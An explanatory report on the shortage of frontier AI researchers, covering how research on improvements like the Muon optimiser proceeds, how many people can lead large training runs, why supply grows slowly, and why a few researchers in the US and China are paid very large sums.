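# The shortage of frontier AI researchers, and whether hiring speeds up progress

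## What do frontier AI researchers do, and how could more of them speed up progress?

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who develop the most capable AI models. Most of them work at a few frontier labs, which are firms or divisions that train models at or near the best current level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. A lab's research staff excludes people who sell the models or look after customers. Labs pay very large sums to hire researchers from one another because they believe that more or better researchers will produce better models sooner. How far this is true depends on what researchers do and what they spend their time waiting for.

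A language model is a neural network, which is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers process trillions of small pieces of text, called tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The final training run produces the model a firm releases. It uses thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for weeks, so researchers test their ideas on smaller models first. The computing power used for these experiments is called research compute, which excludes the power used for the final run and for serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that research compute made up most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

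### One improvement, from idea to release

Muon is a useful case because much of its history is public. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters during training. The long-standing choice, AdamW, works out a separate adjustment for every parameter. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed treating a whole matrix of parameters as one object. Their method takes a running average of recent corrections to the matrix and orthogonalises it, which evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not overwhelm the weak ones. Up to this point, the work depends on people to have the idea, do the mathematics and write the code.

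Researchers then run a small experiment. Jordan and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on a network of 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They reported that Muon improved sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of text) by more than 30 percent and added less than 3 percent to the running time. Runs of this size finish quickly, so the pace depends on how fast researchers work. The five current and former lab researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) saw coding time as the usual constraint on small experiments.

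Researchers also have to interpret the results, which is easy to get wrong. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-ran a test of a proposed refinement to Muon. When both versions used the same settings, the older one seemed to need 1.52 times as much compute to match the refined one. After Xin tuned each version separately, the ratio fell to 1.03. A lab that skipped the tuning would have mistaken a 3 percent improvement for a 52 percent one. The 1.03 figure is provisional, because Xin's largest model had only 15 million active parameters and the advantage that remained after tuning grew with model size.

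The next step is a larger experiment. To make Muon scale, Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, added weight decay, which pulls parameters gently towards zero, and adjusted the size of the updates, according to *MuonAll* (2025). They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that they found Muon twice as compute-efficient as AdamW at larger scale. At this stage the computing takes much longer, and people prepare the run, wait for it and diagnose what went wrong.

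Labs have a routine for testing new model designs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a family of similar models that runs from 365 million active parameters to about 36 billion. Researchers train the existing design at several sizes and fit a curve, L = f(C), that gives the prediction error L for any amount of compute C. If a new design reaches error L′ with compute C′, its efficiency gain is f⁻¹(L′)/C′, the compute the old design would need for the same error divided by the compute the new one used. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30 percent more compute. Researchers look for gains that persist in the larger models, because the apparent benefit of a new idea often shrinks as compute grows.

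Reflection AI, an American start-up, tests every change to its pretraining recipe in the same way and treats differences below 5 percent as noise, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its staff occasionally combine many changes and train the next size up to see whether the changes interfere with one another. They found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. That is four times the size of the network in Muon's first comparison, so a small first test can only be a reason to run a larger one.

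The idea then goes into a final training run. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) notes that developers have used the Muon optimiser for models of up to a trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. At that size, values in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, may start to grow without limit and disrupt training. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes this problem and a modified optimiser, MuonClip, that fixes it.

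Extra researchers can do little to shorten a training run once it has begun, because computers do nearly all the work while people monitor it. Microsoft AI's run processed 30 trillion tokens on 8,192 GPUs. The error jumped several times early on, but staff traced the jumps mainly to programming data and let the run continue. Reflection AI's run used 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks.

Evaluation is the last step, though it also happens during every earlier one. Computers score the model using criteria that people choose. Microsoft AI combines nearly 40 internal tests into one number and gives coding half the weight, so a change that helps with code can score best even if it does little for other languages. The firm also collects human preferences between answers, which show whether higher test scores make for a better experience, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

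### The kinds of work

Muon is used in pretraining, the stage in which a network learns from large amounts of text. Pretraining researchers design the network and choose its optimiser and settings. Experience with very large runs is very valuable because some failures appear only at that scale. For example, Reflection AI's model routes each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The company's staff found that such routing can become unstable at large scale, particularly late in training, and stabilised it by gradually phasing out one correction during the run.

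Infrastructure staff make thousands of chips work as one machine, and they also need experience of working at that scale. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that training with the Muon optimiser on many chips required dividing the calculation among them without repeating it, monitoring attention values with little overhead, and fitting the optimiser's data into memory. A researcher who has only used a few chips will have met few of these problems.

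Post-training turns the pretrained network into something useful. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, one of Forethought's interviewees thought fine-tuning, a simpler form of post-training, was limited more by talent than by compute. That is no longer true of the largest efforts. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more chips than its pretraining used, so experience with large runs now matters in post-training too.

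Data researchers collect, clean and mix training text. Standard filters would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in the technical web collections that Reflection AI used. Researchers do much of this work through many small training runs. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data recipes at 14 sizes with three random starts each, to learn how well small experiments predict the best recipe for a larger model. However, a final run may go through scarce data several times, and a small run that never repeats data will give misleading results about the scarce data.

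Evaluation is probably the area of research that least requires experience with large training runs, but it has other difficulties. Microsoft AI, for example, found that public tests had leaked into its training data and built private ones, some of which it commissioned from subject experts.

All these jobs call for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also includes the ability to recognise a dead end, and describes taste as an area where people still have an advantage over AI for now. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could be improved. One suspected that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, which would make someone who can pick out those few very valuable. Another argued that noisy results limit how good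 anyone can get at choosing, and that many people are already good at it.

### Measuring progress

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a lab can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The estimates they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process, and their own calculation uses threefold. Small improvements can combine to nearly that much, since four 1.3-fold gains would multiply to nearly 2.9-fold if they did not overlap. Anthropic similarly describes the work as mostly scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

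One weakness of the measure is that it treats an improvement as equally valuable at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues (discussed by Cunningham and colleagues) estimate that pretraining progress is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Some discoveries are therefore of little use without a lot of compute.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output, such as the speed of research, when one input, such as the number of researchers, rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If this elasticity were a constant 0.4, a figure used here only for illustration, doubling the number of researchers would make research about 32 percent faster, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. With a constant elasticity of 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed.

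### Three ways to add research labour

A lab can hire more people, hire better people, or get more hours from the people it has. These changes affect different parts of the research cycle.

More researchers can pursue more ideas at once, which helps most where coding holds up small experiments. But they have to share the research compute, and some of their time goes to keeping one another informed or repeating colleagues' tests. Better researchers make each experiment more valuable. One who, like Xin, tunes the old method before praising the new one may keep the lab from using a large run to pursue a false lead, so taste can partly substitute for compute.

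When existing researchers work longer hours, nobody new has to be trained, and the person doing the extra work already knows where the experiment stands. But longer hours do not shorten a run that takes five days, and a tired researcher may choose the next run badly. AI agents now also supply research labour, and can write and run experiments with little supervision.

### One firm's gain and the field's

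When a researcher leaves one lab for another, the total number of researchers stays the same. If ten people move between two equal labs of 100 researchers each, then with the same illustrative elasticity of 0.4, research speeds up by 3.9 percent at the hiring lab and slows by 4.1 percent at the other. The hiring lab gains on its rival both because it speeds up and because the rival slows down, but the combined research speed of the two labs falls very slightly.

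The field can still benefit when a researcher changes labs. The researcher may have more compute at the new lab, may fit its problems better, or may bring knowledge that the new colleagues would otherwise have spent months rediscovering. If the field's progress is measured by the best model anyone has, a move to the leading lab could also advance the field even while total research output falls. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their equations can describe either a single firm or the whole economy. But an elasticity measured at one firm does not carry over to the field when the firm hired its new staff from competitors.

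Published ideas can spread between labs without anyone changing jobs. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained its V4 model with Moonshot's version of Muon, changing one coefficient from 0.2 to 0.18. PyTorch, a widely used public toolkit for training neural networks, now offers Muon with a choice between Jordan's learning-rate rule and Moonshot's. Microsoft AI took its attention layout from Google's Gemma 3 and part of its routing design from Nvidia. Crediting a lab's progress entirely to its own staff therefore overstates the effect of hiring.

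### What "the bottleneck" means

The bottleneck is the input with the highest elasticity, meaning the one that would speed up progress most if it alone increased by a given percentage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to look for it, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Whether coding time or computing time is the main limit can depend on an experiment's scale. If an experiment needs two days of coding and half a day of computing, halving the coding time cuts the total from 2.5 days to 1.5. If the same experiment needs ten days of computing, the total falls only from 12 days to 11, and faster chips would save far more time. Forethought's interviewees likewise said that coding time limits small experiments and compute limits large ones.

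The bottleneck can also change over time. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

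## How many people can do this work, and why are there not more?

Nobody keeps a register of frontier AI researchers, and counts differ widely because they measure different groups. Tens of thousands of people publish at the leading AI conferences. The largest frontier labs employ several thousand people each, many of them in sales or support. Even in a country as big as China, only a few hundred people may be able to lead a large training run. A lab can therefore have many applicants and still struggle to find someone to lead its next model.

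### Authors of conference papers

The widest count comes from research papers. The 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, sampled more than 10,000 of these authors and found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, the figures were 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States.

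The conference was growing, so the number of researchers in the United States may have risen even as their share fell. The 2022 figures also come from a much smaller random sample, so a change of two or three points could easily be chance, though the shifts of 12 and 14 points are probably too large for that.

China's lead is even larger by origin, which Ma and Yang define as the country of a researcher's first degree. About 57 percent of the 2025 authors took that degree in China, up 11 points since 2022, and only 13 percent took it in the United States. China also keeps more of its graduates. In 2025, 69 percent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. The equivalent figure is 89 percent for the United States, 77 percent for South Korea and 60 percent for Europe.

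Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures seem to describe where people have ended up over whole careers rather than a single year's migration. In a sample of a little over 10,000, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent studied there, and the difference of 21 percentage points comes to roughly the reported gain. If the sample is representative, the American gain across all 25,677 authors would be about 5,400.

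Ma and Yang describe NeurIPS authors as elite talent, but most of them have probably never worked on a frontier model. A paper may prove a theorem or test an idea on a network that fits on a few chips, and only a handful of firms train frontier models. Counting conference authors therefore greatly overstates the number of people who can build such models.

A count of conference authors also misses people, because labs keep much of their best work to themselves. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI described their recent models in company reports, and the count would miss anyone who contributed only to those. Google ranked first among institutions in the 2022 study, while Peking University ranked first in 2025. Peking University may have improved, or Google may now publish less of its researchers' work, but the rankings don't show which.

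### Staff at the labs

Employee counts give a closer measure of the frontier workforce. Anthropic's figure is the firmest, because the company had to disclose it before selling shares to the public. Its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is 2.7-fold growth a year. Late in 2023, Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic had started that year with 85 people and that OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770 since February.

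Figures for the other labs are rougher. Staff counts that the research group Epoch AI collected from company statements and press reports imply that between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI grew about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic about threefold. In autumn 2025 market-research firms put OpenAI at around 7,400 people, roughly double what press reports suggested, while estimates for Google DeepMind were about 6,700. The press figure for OpenAI looks more likely, since Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) showed both OpenAI and Anthropic with well below Google DeepMind's headcount at about that time.

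These totals are hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees do support work that at Google would be done by people outside Google DeepMind. A count of DeepMind's staff therefore leaves out jobs that a count of OpenAI's includes. Epoch AI also warns that a figure reported on a given day may be months old. At a firm growing 2.7-fold a year, a three-month-old count would be about a fifth too low.

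Much of the recent hiring has little to do with research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, categorized the roles open at the labs in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of open roles in selling products and helping customers use them grew from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in all, only about 50 of them in research.

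Job postings are an imperfect guide to who works at a lab. As Denain and Hutcheson note, one listing may lead to ten hires or to none, and a team with many openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. The research category probably also leaves out some engineers who keep training clusters running, though they count as research staff here. Labs also often approach well-known researchers directly, so the most sought-after people may never answer an advertisement.

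Technical teams fell from 61 to 56 percent of Anthropic's staff, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news account of a study the company published in October 2026. Applied to the staff counts in the share filing, those percentages give about 570 technical employees at the end of 2024 and about 3,000 in September 2026. The dates of the percentages and the staff counts may not match exactly, and the later number includes people who build products. Total headcount therefore greatly overstates the number of researchers, but the technical workforce still grew about fivefold in less than two years, even as Anthropic hired heavily in sales.

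### People who can lead a large training run

Estimates of the smallest group come mainly from people trying to hire its members. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese business-news article about the competition for AI staff, quotes a recruiter who estimates that 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. A human resources employee at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company's list had a few hundred names when it began a concentrated search for core researchers in 2024.

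The recruiter's figure is one person's estimate, and nobody has published a method behind it. Recruiters also have a reason to make their candidates sound rare. ByteDance's list does not really confirm the figure, because a list of people worth hiring away may include specialists who have never led a pretraining run. Still, the two figures are of the same order. If Carnegie's sample is representative, about 10,500 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors worked in China, so there would be about one person able to lead a large run for every 50 of them.

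There is even less public evidence about American labs. According to 华尔街见闻, recruiters trying to bring researchers to China tell them that at OpenAI they may be one of several hundred top researchers. That figure comes from a sales pitch, and "top researcher" is a broader category than "able to lead pretraining".

Employers can see who has led a large training run much more easily than who could lead one if given the chance. Suppose ten firms each train large models and give 20 people a leading part in the work. A recruiter would count 200 experienced people, even if another 2,000 had the ability. The recruiter's estimate may therefore reflect the number of openings as much as the number of people with talent.

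### Why the supply grows slowly

Newcomers to frontier AI research need equipment they cannot buy, so high pay does not draw people in as it normally would in other occupations. One day of a final training run like Microsoft AI's uses nearly 200,000 GPU-hours. 华尔街见闻 puts the computing cost of one complete experiment on a large base model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes more than 100 million. A mistake can cost more than several researchers earn in a year, so firms have good reason to give the work to someone who has done it before.

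The number of full-size runs limits how many people can learn at once. Suppose a lab carries out two a year and brings five newcomers into the small group that directs each one. It would produce ten experienced people a year, however many researchers it hired. A new firm that acquires a large cluster adds places to learn, but it also needs experienced people to get started, so at first it makes the shortage worse.

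The experience employers want also keeps changing. By 2024, Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had directed training on more than 4,000 GPUs, when few people had used even 1,000. Investors rushed to back Liu's start-up. The prized qualification in China is now experience with 10,000 chips, according to 华尔街见闻. Reflection AI used about that many for its reinforcement learning. A researcher who spends a few years away from the largest clusters may return to problems that did not exist before.

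Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which they learned by doing the work and which nobody has written down. Chinese researchers talk about a model's "recipe", which covers its size, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. A published report may list the final choices, but it usually includes much less about the failed attempts that led to them, and researchers need to know about those attempts when conditions change. 华尔街见闻 compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where firms found it hard to fully describe process settings and manufacturing know-how in patents.

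Anyone can now read that the jumps in error during Microsoft AI's run were harmless, but the person in charge of another run still has to decide, while thousands of chips are working, whether a new jump is also harmless or means that the model is failing. People get better at such decisions by making them, and there are few runs on which to practise.

ByteDance's choice of leaders is some evidence that direct experience matters. Zhu Wenjia, who first led its model division, was an experienced engineer who had worked mostly on search, recommendation and advertising. ByteDance later brought in Wu Yonghui, a former research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had worked closely on its Gemini models. 华尔街见闻 concludes that model training needs leaders who have done it themselves. One appointment is weak evidence, though, because the effect of a leader's experience can't be separated from the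 effects of everything else that changed at the company.

Universities produce new researchers slowly. A doctorate often takes about five years, so a student who began one in autumn 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would finish in 2027. Few universities have thousands of GPUs to spare, so most graduates will have worked with small models. This prepares them well for small initial experiments but gives them little practice with very large training runs.

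Openings for beginners may also be shrinking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as its use of AI agents expanded. According to 凤凰网, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff. If other labs do the same, fewer people will get the first job that leads to a more senior one.

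So far, however, Anthropic probably employs more beginners than before. Applying the percentages to the estimates of technical staff above gives about 120 junior employees at the start of 2025 and more than 400 in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it, shortly before the company's expected stock-market listing. Anthropic sells AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that they can do junior work.

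Immigration rules affect where researchers can work, and American labs depend heavily on people from abroad. Of all the 2025 authors, 34 percent worked in the United States, and Carnegie's percentages imply that only about 12 percent both worked there and took their first degree there. About two-thirds of the authors in the United States had therefore taken their first degree abroad. Nearly all the authors in China had studied there.

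Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay in China. AI industry jobs there have become easier to find, and tighter visa rules have made it harder to enter the United States, particularly for graduate students in science and engineering. Ma and Yang do not measure the two effects separately. The American order they cite dates from 2020, before both of the counts they compare, so it can explain the change only if its effects built up over time. That is plausible, because a student kept out in 2021 might otherwise have been publishing from an American university by 2025.

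The United States still attracts Chinese researchers. In 2022 it had 46 Chinese-origin authors for every American-origin author in China, and in 2025 it had 30. The share of US-based authors with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points.

When the United States refuses a researcher a visa, American labs lose a candidate, but the researcher may well join a lab in another country and still contribute to the field. Total progress slows mainly if the researcher ends up with less research compute or in a job that doesn't use their skills.

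### How quickly newcomers catch up

The labs' growth is a reason to doubt that the skills take very long to acquire. In early 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI had about 460 employees combined, and Anthropic alone now has about 3,000 technical staff. Some of the newcomers learned the work at Google or another lab, but there cannot have been enough experienced people to fill all the posts. Since both firms have stayed at the frontier while growing, many of the newcomers must have become useful fairly quickly.

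Short tenure supports the same conclusion. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He inferred this from the company's age and growth, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. If staff numbers grow 2.7-fold a year and nobody leaves, they double about every eight and a half months, so half of the employees have joined within that time.

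Tenure at one company is different from experience in the field, however, and a few long-serving staff may direct everyone else. The figures suggest that newcomers can contribute within months when they join an experienced team, but they are little help in estimating how soon the same people could lead a training run. Labs publish hardly anything about how long new researchers take to become productive, so the evidence is indirect.

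Another clue is how young some researchers in China are. 华尔街见闻 describes a frontline researcher born in 1998 whom a leading company hired away, and an intern born in 2000 or later who had a job waiting after graduation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent each have dozens of top new graduates on special terms. People in key posts at start-ups such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu also tend to be young. Firms will evidently pay a great deal for people with little or no full-time experience, although they may be paying more for promise than for immediate output.

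Youth is less of a disadvantage in frontier AI research than in most technical fields because the work is so new that nobody has 20 years' experience of training large language models. A 28-year-old who joined a lab straight from university may have worked on more large training runs than a 45-year-old who spent most of their career on search engines.

Publication also makes some knowledge less scarce. DeepSeek, for example, could adopt Moonshot's version of Muon without repeating the work of making it scale. People who change employers spread know-how too, so a recipe that only one lab has today may be common knowledge in a year or two. By then, labs will be looking for people who understand newer recipes.

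Part of the shortage may come from the way firms search. One recruiter told 华尔街见闻 that a hiring website will turn up thousands of ordinary programmers but fewer than ten people who work on large models. Recruiters instead look through the author lists of conference papers and the contributors to public code, rely on personal contacts, and wait near the gates of Tsinghua and Peking universities. These methods are likely to miss an able engineer who has neither a good paper nor the right friends.

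Firms can make the pool of researchers look smaller by employing more than they need. An employee told 华尔街见闻 that ByteDance keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas of research, so that one can take over if a competitor hires away the other. This leaves fewer qualified people for other firms to hire. But it also shows that ByteDance can find or train two groups capable of the same work, which would be very difficult if only a few people could do it.

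Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a particular area, according to Wilmers and colleagues. This could open the work to more people, such as a physicist who designs experiments well but has never trained a language model. But the company's new positions are mostly at middle and senior levels, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). Judgment is hard to verify in someone without a track record, so managers who want more of it may ask for more experience.

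Each lab has a good reason to prefer experienced candidates, even if beginners could learn the job. The lab that trains a beginner pays for supervision, research compute and mistakes, and a rival may hire that person a year later. Hiring someone another lab has trained avoids most of those costs. But it does not add to the number of trained people, so if every lab relies on it, the shortage will persist even if many more people could learn the work.

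## Why are a few researchers paid so much?

Anthropic and OpenAI each spend more than a million dollars a year on the average employee, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. These researchers are probably better at the work than their colleagues, but not a hundred times better. The gap in pay also depends on how much computing power a researcher's ideas affect, and on what a rival lab could do if it hired that researcher.

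### Pay at the American labs

The firmest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year. The average covers everyone from salespeople to senior researchers, and it seems to be the quarter's cost divided by the headcount at the end of the quarter. Anthropic had fewer staff for most of the quarter, so the true average was probably nearer $120,000 a month.

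OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported from the *Wall Street Journal*. This figure excludes salaries and bonuses, and it comes from projections that OpenAI showed investors, according to Quartz, so the final figure may differ. The awards equalled 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue and were about 34 times what large technology companies typically gave before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. In August 2025 OpenAI also gave its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth several million dollars, CTech reports.

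Neither company publishes a separate average for its research staff, who probably earn more than these figures suggest. In October 2025, more than 600 OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to the Chinese essay *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). Much of that money probably came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation after it awarded the shares, so the sale is a poor guide to what the company meant to pay.

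Salaries vary much less than stock. In Israel, the most sought-after AI researchers get 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). Generative AI developers there averaged about 46,800 shekels a month in the first half of 2025, so even the highest of these salaries is less than twice the average.

### Offers above $100 million

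The largest reported offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025, when it was recruiting for a new AI lab. Some exceeded $100 million in total first-year compensation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which also cites a *WIRED* report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) mentions a reported offer of $250 million over four years to a start-up's co-founder. The *Wall Street Journal* put an offer to another founder, Andrew Tulloch, at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years.

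Meta disputes several of these figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in annual pay. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay, according to 宁. Altman had an interest in making Meta's recruits seem motivated by money, and Meta had an interest in keeping other candidates from expecting as much. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making very large offers. Stone and Mann could both be right if the $100 million was a first-year total of salary, bonus and stock rather than a signing bonus.

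Offers of this size were rare even at Meta. The company more typically offered elite researchers tens of millions of dollars, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery*. Most of the money was stock that Meta would hand over across several years, so its value depended on Meta's share price and on the recruit staying. A $300 million package spread evenly over four years comes to $75 million a year, 50 times OpenAI's average stock award.

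### Pay in China

Chinese pay is lower but rising quickly. In September 2026 华尔街见闻 described four levels of annual package:

| Group | Annual package | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Top model researchers | Over 100 million yuan | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | Over 10 million yuan | About 10 to 20 at each large company |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | Several dozen at each company |
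| Ordinary algorithm researchers | 2 to 3 million yuan | The largest group |

A new recruit to ByteDance has a package of 6 million yuan. It combines cash, bonuses, ByteDance options and shares tied to the company's chatbot, Doubao, the recruit told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in an article carried by 华尔街见闻. A year earlier, an ordinary researcher would have expected about 1 million yuan. Doctoral interns in the most important areas earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while the average doctoral intern two years ago earned about 10,000 yuan a month.

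Recruiters gave lower figures for the top of the market in December 2026, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They said specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot routinely get 10 million yuan or more in cash and equity, and that an offer below 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) is no longer competitive for a senior DeepSeek researcher. Both accounts can be true if only a handful of people earn the 100 million yuan that 华尔街见闻 mentions.

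Estimates for new graduates differ more. 饶 (2026) reports in *清华博士生被劝弃学入职* that the leading companies' special programmes for graduates paid an average of 2 to 3 million yuan in 2026, up from 1 to 2 million the year before. Outside those programmes, a new doctoral graduate with relevant internships could expect 600,000 to 800,000 yuan. Nearly all the Chinese figures come from recruiters or anonymous employees, and 宁 warns that companies have not confirmed the most striking ones, such as a reported offer of 8 million yuan to a new graduate.

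### Why a small advantage can be worth a lot

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in skill can lead to large differences in income. This happens when several mediocre performers are a poor substitute for one excellent one, and technology lets one person serve a very large market. A singer records a song once, and a million copies cost little more to make than a thousand, so listeners can all choose the slightly better singer, who then earns far more than the next best. If singers could only perform in a village hall, the better one would earn very little extra.

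Once a researcher has found a way to save compute, the lab can use it in every experiment at almost no extra cost, much as a recording can be copied. A method that saves a share s of an annual compute budget C is worth s × C a year. If a lab spends $5 billion a year on research compute, a researcher whose methods save 2 percent is worth $100 million a year to it, which is $50 million more than one whose methods save 1 percent. For a university group with an annual compute budget of $500,000, the same difference would be worth $5,000 a year.

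Real budgets give similar or larger figures. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and development compute at $4.1 billion, based on reporting by *The Information*. That includes final training runs, where many of the same methods also save money. One percent of that budget is $41 million.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It had spent $8.9 billion in the whole first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company does not say how much went to research and how much to serving customers. In 2025 research and development took about 60 percent of its compute spending, by Epoch AI's figures. If the share is now between one-third and 60 percent,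 saving 1 percent of research compute would be worth roughly $130 million to $240 million a year at the third-quarter rate of spending. In 2023 Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute for all purposes, so the same skill could have saved it at most $4.3 million.

宁 reports that recruiters in China make a rougher version of this calculation. They reason that a frontier model can cost more than $100 million to train, and that one top specialist may save compute worth tens of millions by improving the training strategy.

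These sums are the most a lab should be willing to pay, which may be much more than it has to pay. If the only other lab that wants the better researcher spends $2 billion a year on research compute, the extra percentage point is worth $20 million to that lab. The lab with $5 billion can hire the researcher for a premium slightly above $20 million and keep most of the $50 million gain. If the rival also has $5 billion, competition could push the premium close to the full $50 million. Top pay therefore rises when several labs have very large budgets, even if the researchers are no better than before.

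The calculation also assumes that a lab can tell the two researchers apart. Reflection AI treats differences below 5 percent as noise when it tests a change to its pretraining recipe, so it might well not be able to tell whether one person's idea had saved 1 percent or 2. A lab would have to judge from a long record of successful ideas, many of which came from teams. Labs that pay tens of millions for a researcher are therefore paying partly for reputation, and will sometimes misjudge who is better.

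### Bidding to keep someone from a rival

A lab may pay a researcher more than the value they add to its own work, because losing them to a competitor would hurt it. 宁 argues that employers set the highest salaries this way, based on how much they would lose if a rival made the hire.

Suppose a researcher would add $50 million to the value of either of two equal labs, and the lab that misses out would lose $30 million in sales to its stronger rival. Each lab should be willing to bid up to $80 million. At that price, both labs end up $30 million worse off, the winner because it pays $80 million for $50 million of research and the loser because it loses sales. Both would have done better if neither had been able to make the hire, but neither can safely stop bidding while the other continues. The researcher collects the extra $30 million, and the field gets no more research than it would have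 at $50 million.

Late in 2025 a large technology company offered core engineers at leading Chinese start-ups three times their salaries, and the start-ups raised packages to about 10 million yuan to keep their staff, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves*. The engineers had not become three times as productive, so the raises are consistent with defensive bidding. But they are weak evidence for it, because ordinary competition would also raise the pay of people who had been earning less than they were worth. To show that a bid was defensive, one would need to know what the buyer expected to lose if the bid failed.

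Pay also seems to depend on whether someone is looking for a job. One recruiter said that a new doctoral graduate in the right specialism may be paid about twice as much as someone with a similar academic background and two or three years of work experience. The graduate can compare many new offers at once, while the experienced researcher may still be on a salary set before market pay rose.

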